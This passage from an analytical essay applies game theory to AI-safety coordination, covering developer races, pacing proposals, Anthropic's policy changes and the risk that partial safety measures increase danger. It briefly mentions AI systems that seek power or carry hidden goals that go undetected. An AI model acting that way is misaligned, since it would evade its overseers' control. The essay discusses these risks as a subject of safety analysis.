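| **First is careless** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where neither is. Care is a required measure, and q is the chance that the other developer is careful. The break-even completion probability is 3 / 10, or 0.3.

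That is easy to reach with one trustworthy rival and harder with many. If each of the other developers is careful with probability 0.9, independently, then q, the probability that all of them are careful, is 0.81 with two others, 0.39 with nine and 0.28 with twelve. With twelve, each developer should stop being careful, even though each of the others is very likely to be careful.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found the same effect of group size in a 1990 experiment. Students chose an effort from 1 to 7, paid for their own effort, and earned money according to the lowest effort in the group. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. In each of seven groups of 14 to 16 students, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds. When students played repeatedly with one partner, most settled on 7.

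### The threshold game

In a *threshold game*, contributions help only if their total is large enough, but it doesn't matter who makes them. Suppose five developers can each contribute one unit of safety work, and three units are enough to avoid a disaster. Avoiding the disaster is again worth 10 to each developer, and contributing reduces a developer's own payoff by 3.

| Other developers who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from not contributing |
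|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 7 | 10 |

As with the points in the three-pillars post, a contribution changes the outcome only when the others fall just short, which here means that exactly two of the other four contribute. If each of them contributes independently with probability x, the chance of this is 6x²(1 − x)², which is above the break-even 0.3 only when x is between about 0.34 and 0.66. A developer who is too confident in the others is therefore tempted to leave the work to them, unlike in the weakest-link game, where confidence in the others always strengthens the case for care.

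The game still has good equilibria. If exactly three developers contribute, none of them wants to stop, because stopping would cause the disaster. But this only works if they know that three are needed.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool, plus a separate fund of €20. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

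Ten groups played each of four versions. When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it or came close. Making the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, changed little. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, contributions collapsed, whether or not the students knew the size of the loss.

The payoffs explain why. A student who holds back one of the expensive chips saves €0.95 after allowing for the lost payment. If the group stands at exactly 150 and everyone knows the threshold, holding back that chip costs the student €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, holding it back costs the student only €0.15 on average, a hundredth as much. The group would still gain from the chip, because ten people share the benefit, but each member does better by holding back. Uncertainty about the threshold turns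 a coordination problem into a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if everyone cooperated.

With a range of w chips, holding back costs €15 / w, which equals the €0.95 saved when w is about 16. Cooperation should therefore be possible with a range of 145 to 155 but not with one of 135 to 165. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges between the two extremes and found such a dividing line. Groups with uncertainty below it often avoided the disaster, while groups above it almost never did. Reducing the uncertainty therefore achieved little unless it brought a group below the line.

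Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested whether an early-warning signal could do this during the game. Groups began with a wide range for the threshold, and some then received a signal that narrowed it. A signal accurate to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. A signal accurate to within 30% did not help.

These experiments are good evidence about incentives. The students played for real money and could talk beforehand, and whether similar groups of students cooperated depended on one feature of the game. That should worry anyone who expects a shared fear of disaster to make AI developers cooperate, because nobody can say within 10%, or even 30%, how capable a model has to be before it becomes uncontrollable.

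These experiments don't show how likely AI developers are to cooperate. There are only a few leading companies, which probably helps, as small groups did in Van Huyck's experiment with pairs. The companies also watch each other for years, and governments can impose binding rules on them. Other differences suggest that cooperation will be harder. Every student faced the same loss and knew the odds, while developers disagree about whether there is a threshold. Developers could also earn billions by contributing less than the others, far more than any student could gain.

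### Two firms that can race or pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that profit motive. Two firms develop AI, each at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe at the time, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, so the other firm is in equal danger even if it is below the threshold.

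On a log scale, each unit of capability adds α to a firm's own profit and subtracts β from its rival's, where α is greater than β. The firms discount the future at a rate r. They can *pace*, which means advancing at speed g to stay level with the safety threshold and running no risk.

Suppose for now that the danger is the same at any height above the threshold, and call its rate λ. If both firms pace, profits grow at a rate of g × (α − β). If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the danger works like extra discounting. The value of each path to a firm, relative to its present profit, is

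pacing = 1 / (r − g × (α − β))

racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Racing is worth more to both firms than pacing when λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β). Pacing then can't last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing alone.

If λ is higher, both firms would prefer pacing, but they may still race. If both give up one unit of capability, each loses α but regains β because its rival also slows, whereas a firm that gives up a unit alone loses the full α. The danger avoided is at most λ / (1 − g) either way, so slowing down can be worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above (1 − g) × α. Then a firm with a small lead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows.

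With α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1:

| Danger (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

In the middle two rows, the firms face something like the first table in this section, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the label "prisoner's dilemma" instead. The difference matters for policy because firms in a coordination game need assurance about each other, while in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to change the payoffs, for example by fining whoever races.

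Whether a pacing equilibrium leads to pacing depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, so they keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier to sustain.

### Why faster safety progress helps but may not be enough

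A funder can't choose λ but may be able to raise g by paying for safety research. When safety progresses faster, a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it. With constant danger, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cut-offs to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes the only equilibrium in all four rows of the table.

That result depends on the full danger appearing the moment a firm crosses the threshold. If the danger instead grows in proportion to the distance above it, at a rate κ, the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh give these cut-offs for the same α, β and r:

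| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is an equilibrium if κ is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 4 |

Faster safety progress still favours pacing. If κ is 2.5, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes pacing possible, and if κ is 5, it makes racing impossible. But if κ is 3, both equilibria exist at every speed in the table. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, they give up almost nothing by pacing, but they also avoid little danger, because racing would take them above the threshold only slowly.

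Safety research can be worth more than its direct effect because it may also make rivals more likely to hold back. But firms that expect each other to race may keep racing despite the research, and funders would then have to pay for something that changes those expectations.

### Hidden capabilities

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival can't see the capability during the lag, so a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race for the whole of L before the rival reacts. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too, so a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

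With constant danger and the same numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that a much shorter period of secrecy can break an agreement when firms have only a weak reason to keep it. If λ is above 1, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because the danger alone deters cheating. With a lag, however, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of danger.

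Outside evaluators who work inside the companies would shorten the lag, which makes them useful even if they detect no dangerous behaviour. The same inspection can raise p by finding a fault and raise q by reassuring a rival.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. The first 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

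The tools would not slow AI development by themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, as saying they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. If a coordinated slowdown is impossible without the tools, they are a required measure, and q is the chance that governments and companies would use them in time. Having the tools could also raise q, because a company is more likely to agree to a limit if it can check that others are keeping it.

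The statement's limited request probably explains the number of signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the statement for separating the groundwork for a slowdown from the decision to slow down, which let people sign without agreeing that the time had come. According to a count quoted there, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quoted there, thought the statement played down the danger and asked how security measures and oversight would help once AI was improving itself in earnest.

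A signature is also weak evidence of what a company will do when slowing down becomes expensive. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. That would have required more of them and been stronger evidence.

### What one company can do alone

In 2023, Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public risk reports. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

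Its reason was a weakest-link argument. If careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the means to do safety research. Coinlive reported that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic repeated the point in June, saying that a slowdown by one company could backfire by letting less cautious developers catch up. The company had its own evidence of how fast the race was going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May.

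The argument is right about a company that is behind or level with its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so such a company can't reduce it by stopping. A leader can, but only until a rival catches up. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses, the frontier doesn't advance for three months. If it slows to half speed instead, its rival needs six months to catch up. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what safety researchers do with the time and whether the rival keeps racing after it catches up.

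Anthropic has since done more by itself than this argument implies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in September with three steps:

1. outside evaluators work inside every leading company, with access like an employee's;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
3. democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

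Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and said the other two needed coordination. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Governments were less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

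There had been some progress by the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) pointed to a White House accord that supported steps like the embedded evaluators and to a hotline between the US and China for reporting incidents. Amodei still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making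 later models more capable.

### The critics

The delay may be smaller than it looks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research continued during it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei's proposed law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

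Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about q. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, but he says little about other countries when he argues this. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

Outsiders also can't check the training-run delay of more than a month that Anthropic reported to investors in October. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on Anthropic's stock-market listing, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The essay accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, restraint that a rival can't see gives the rival no reason to hold back too. The embedded evaluators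 could change that if they report on such dates.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motive. Outlook Business reported that when Anthropic called in June for a way to slow down, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company didn't plan to use it. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, said Anthropic was asking the government to save people from Anthropic. The delay in November is some evidence against Marcus's view, but six weeks was a small sacrifice for a company that kept releasing products.

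Max Tegmark, a longtime campaigner for AI regulation, blames AI companies for the race that they say leaves them no choice. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he said the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is the most damaging of the criticisms for anyone estimating q. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, after years when it could have helped change the rules they all follow, has partly made its own forecast come true.

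The forecast may also be wrong about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If much of their progress depends on that learning, an American slowdown would slow them too. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. If so, slowing down would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than the companies fear, though Chinese companies with fewer ideas to copy might start to produce their own.

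### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have studied a simpler form of the question behind these disputes: should we take the first step of a good plan if we could take the later steps but probably won't?

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, imagined Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a new book. The best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, though nothing prevents him from writing it. If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less suitable who will write it on time. The worst outcome is that he accepts and nobody writes a review.

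*Possibilists* say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because they judge an action by what would actually happen if he took it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the two sides disagree about whether how people would freely act affects what they are obliged to do.

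Each answer has an awkward result. If he takes the possibilists' advice, the book goes without a review. The actualists' advice seems to excuse him from a duty because he is lazy. It also appears contradictory, since Jackson and Pargetter hold both that he ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review after accepting, so if he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that obligation.

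In the original case, he is certain not to write the review if he accepts. Suppose instead that he would write it with probability q, and that a review by him is worth 10, a review by the other reviewer is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. An actualist who doesn't know what he will do can apply the report's break-even rule, comparing 10 × q with 6 and advising him to accept if q is above 0.6. A possibilist would in effect set q to 1, because the invited reviewer is able to write the review.

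This looks like the error Yudkowsky warned against, of assuming a favourite plan will work, except that the later step is the professor's own choice, and it is odd for him to treat that choice as outside his control. The dispute therefore doesn't arise for a donor who pays for tools that only governments can use. The donor can't choose for governments, so even a possibilist donor should use an honest estimate of q.

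Possibilists and actualists disagree about a company that pays for dangerous-capability tests while expecting to ignore bad results, or a government that builds the means to slow AI but probably won't use them. A possibilist would tell both to go ahead and then follow through. An actualist would ask what would actually happen, including whether the test would reassure people into taking more risk. The actualist has the better answer about where money should go, because a test protects nobody if its results are ignored. But a company can't defend ignoring a bad result by saying it always expected to.

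People who distrust their future selves can also make the later step harder to avoid. Procrastinate could accept and give the editor £500 to keep if the review doesn't arrive. If that raised the chance of his writing it from 0.2 to 0.8, he should accept on either view. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was an attempt at such a commitment, but Anthropic could rewrite it and did so in February 2026.

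## When a partial measure increases the danger

A safety test that nobody acts on can do damage as well as waste money. Managers may release a model because it comes with a test report, or customers may trust it with more than they otherwise would. So far, the break-even rule has assumed that a funder loses only the money if the rest of the plan fails. If the investment also causes expected harm h in that case, its worth after cost is

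Δ × q × V − (1 − q) × h − c

and it pays only if

q > (c + h) / (Δ × V + h)

When a measure is strictly required, the outcome is unsafe whenever the other requirements fail, whatever the funder does. In that case, h represents a larger or earlier disaster than would otherwise have happened. When a measure only helps, h can also include disasters that would not otherwise have happened.

In the earlier example of a $5 million test with $1 billion at stake, Δ × V is $50 million. The last column assumes a q of 0.3.

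| Harm if the rest fails (h) | Break-even completion probability | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | $10 million |
| $5 million | 0.18 | $6.5 million |
| $20 million | 0.36 | −$4 million |
| $50 million | 0.55 | −$25 million |

A harm of $20 million is only 2% of the value at stake, but it reverses the decision because the test can add at most $50 million. With that much harm, even a free test would be worth running only if q were above 0.29. A funder who knows only that q is between 0 and 0.4 and uses minimax regret should refuse to pay for the test if h is above $6.25 million.

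### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the most sweeping argument that safety measures cause this kind of harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from higher up may kill her rather than break a few bones.

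Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they delay that failure while AI keeps improving.
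4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They discuss three kinds of reply.

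According to *Optimism*, failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The reply is that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. If AI itself supplies the protection, its power to protect and its power to harm may fluctuate, and one bad period is enough for a disaster.

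Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage, like putting a net below a climber. Critics reply that the same fallible people have to build the net, and that mitigation may also make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the year in which it happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average, even though the average year is the same. But the critics concede that some measures are worth having even if they help the climber get higher, such as handles in the rock that she can also grab as she falls.

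*Holism* is the reply that safety measures should be judged by more than the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if nothing can save the town and city. The paper accepts this but doubts that AI disaster is that certain, and adds that AI which seems safe could attract investment and bring the disaster forward. Another holist reply is that AI may do enough good before it fails to justify the risk, which the paper considers too speculative.

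### What chance of success defeats the argument

In the formula, certain failure means that q is zero, so any measure that costs money or does harm is a bad investment. With a positive q, the answer depends on what an early failure would lead to. Suppose that without the measure AI fails early, and that this leads to lasting safety with probability t, because people either stop or learn how to continue safely. Otherwise a large disaster follows later. With the measure, there is no early failure, and AI either stays safe, with probability s, or causes the large disaster. The measure is better if

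s > t − (harm of the early failure / harm of the later disaster)

Suppose the later disaster would be 100 times as bad as the early failure.

| Chance that an early failure leads to lasting safety (t) | Chance of lasting success the measure needs (s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.3 | Above 0.29 |
| 0.05 | Above 0.04 |
| 0 | Any, including zero |

The climber is in the first row, because a broken ankle ends her climb. In the last row, an early failure adds to the harm without preventing anything, as in the village. So even someone who is certain that the measure will eventually fail can't conclude that it is harmful unless they also believe that an early failure would do some good.

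The reply about learning is therefore the most important one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, and that institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI. But if institutions learn that slowly, t is low, which weakens the case for letting AI fail early. The argument works only if people learn a lot from a small accident and very little from safety research. That is possible, since an accident can persuade a government that has ignored researchers for years, but anyone making the argument needs evidence for it.

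The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence that t is low for failures of that size, since companies paused some work for weeks and then resumed it. A failure with thousands of deaths would probably lead to stronger action, but we can't count on it being contained. Companies also needed safety work to learn from the incidents, because someone had to read the transcripts, trace the causes and test the newer models. A measure that reveals failures early has the opposite effect to chalk. The argument that partial measures increase the danger applies better to a patch that removes the visible faults and leaves the deeper one.

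The climbing analogy also fits poorly with proposals to halt AI development, which would keep the climber near the ground. A LessWrong commenter who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues made this objection, pointing out that halting is the main measure that people such as Yudkowsky call for. Another commenter agreed with the paper that alignment methods could increase the danger, but noted that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, withholding such methods would not hold developers back.

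### How a safer technology can lead to riskier use

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. This is called *risk compensation*: taking more risk because a measure has made an activity safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a model of a single AI lab to work out when this effect should be large.

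Other people do S units of safety work, and the lab then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab values survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI, and it values a catastrophe at zero. It does best by setting C to S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is below k.

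The table uses k = 10. The last column also caps useful capability at 30, above which the lab would gain nothing even if there were no danger.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab would choose without a limit | Chance of survival without a limit | Chance of survival with a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 74% |
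| 300 | 290 | 38% | 90% |

Every increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely until the lab reaches the limit, after which more safety work helps. If there is no limit, safety work always adds to the danger. Aircraft followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost no one would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless flight.

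Compensation is therefore large when people are holding back a lot for safety. One commenter on the post saw no such restraint in AI and concluded that safety work was purely beneficial until that changed. The post's author mostly agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow as systems became more powerful and more dangerous. Anthropic's six-week training delay showed some restraint, but far less than the lab in the first row, which deploys nothing.

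The commenter also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the danger is. Such agreement is valuable when everyone is holding back, because the developer most likely to go ahead is the one who underestimates the risk most.

### Safe enough for the developer but not for society

A developer that bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe will accept more risk than society should, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's example. Suppose a company will release a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, while society should accept no more than 1%. If research lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, the company releases a system it would otherwise have held back. The system is safer than before, but the public now faces a risk of 8% instead of none.

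The company might have released the system at a 12% risk anyway, because it misjudged the risk or because competition forced it to. In that case, the research lowers the risk from 12% to 8%. Ignoring the system's benefits, the research reduces the danger on average only if the chance of a release without it is above two thirds. Research that cuts the risk below 1% is safe to fund whether or not the company would have released the system without it.

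A partial measure is most dangerous when it fixes small faults that would have kept a product off the market but leaves large ones that show up only in more powerful systems. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injures babies. If researchers fix that fault but not the one that would make a much more capable robot seek power, they remove a commercial obstacle and leave the catastrophic risk in place. Partial progress is more likely to help if failures become gradually less harmful as alignment improves.

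### Two states racing for a risky technology

Competition makes compensation harder to predict. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it has a fixed chance of moving up one level, and it can either wait or deploy a version of the technology up to its own level.

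A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also riskier, because the state has had less time to understand it. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without danger. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the *enmity* between them.

The next table starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. It applies the model's rules to the paper's low-enmity example, where e is 0.3 and each deployment of a version one level below a state's knowledge carries a 5% risk. When more than one equilibrium is possible, the table uses the safest.

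| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version, and both deploy their most powerful if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

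In this example, reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely. Once both states are deploying that version, further improvements reduce the danger, but even a risk of 6% leaves the world worse off than a risk of 22% did.

The effect depends on states having been cautious beforehand. With higher enmity, states deploy the riskiest versions sooner, so safety improvements are more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety insights until they can cut the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. Lower enmity never increases the danger in their examples.

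They also find that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if it hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with its current technology. The model assumes that a perfectly safe version of the technology exists and is only a few steps away. If states doubted this, they would have less reason to wait, so a safety improvement would have less caution to undo.

### How large the offset has been

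Experience in other fields suggests that the size of the offset varies widely. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where driving a little faster can win a race. In a 1980s trial in Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks.

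Seat belts are a case where the offset was small. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced traffic deaths, though by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive more carelessly. A commuter gains little from driving recklessly, whereas a racing driver can gain a great deal. AI developers look more like racing drivers in this respect, which is a reason for concern, but the comparison doesn't show how large the offset would be.

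*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested more directly whether people respond to risk. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in an imaginary AI race. Each safe choice moved a player forward one step, while each unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

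Players chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%. This counts against strong compensation, because people who don't become more careful when the danger rises may not become more reckless when it falls. Unsafe choices looked more common at 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, like the frustrated laggard in Stafford's model. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last analyses in advance. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a risk they share with everyone else.

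### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general reason to distrust partial improvements, the *theory of the second best*. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

A polluting monopoly is a simple example. Suppose a factory can sell one unit of its product at just under $100 and must cut the price by $1 for each additional unit. Each unit costs $20 to make and causes $50 of pollution damage. A monopolist makes the most profit by selling 40 units at $60, while competing firms would sell 80 units at $20. The table gives the value to buyers minus the cost of production and the damage.

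| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution tax | $400 | −$800 |
| A tax of $50 a unit | $337.50 | $450 |

When a monopolist pollutes, the best outcome needs both competition and a pollution tax. If the tax is politically impossible, ending the monopoly does a lot of harm, because the monopolist's high prices were limiting production and therefore pollution.

People won't let a model run a power grid if it makes frequent mistakes. Making models reliable removes that reason for caution, so if nobody can detect hidden goals, it may lead people to hand over control that they should have kept. The best outcome requires both reliable models and a way to detect hidden goals.

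A partial measure can increase the danger when meeting one requirement changes how people act on another, an effect represented by h. This can't happen in the product formula, p × q, because raising either chance never lowers the result. The theory implies that a partial improvement may not help on its own, even if it is part of the best plan, but not that such improvements usually do harm. A funder still has to find out which flaw is limiting which danger.

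### False assurance

A safety measure can increase the danger if it replaces a better one. Suppose 20% of a company's new models would cause harm if released without containment, and containment would prevent that harm in 80% of cases. With containment alone, the chance of harm from a new model is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The company then buys a test that catches 60% of the dangerous models, discards every model that fails, and releases the rest without containment. The chance of harm rises to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

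| Safeguards | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Containment only | 4% |
| The test only | 8% |
| Both | 1.6% |

Replacing containment with the test doubles the danger, even though the test works as promised. As a replacement, the test would have to catch more than 80% of dangerous models to be an improvement, but it would help alongside containment even if it caught very few.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations can fully follow their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. They compare AI development with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation starts accepting warning signs as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Before the Challenger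 disaster, for instance, engineers had seen damaged seals on shuttle flights that returned safely.

Three disasters can show how safety processes fail, but not how often, because accidents that a process prevented don't leave a similar record. The disasters are a reason to check what a process has changed. If a company has never delayed or altered a release because of a test, the test may be doing little except making people more confident.

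### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule can also lead one company to leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, the generalist brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level.

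In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Safety from the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
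| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

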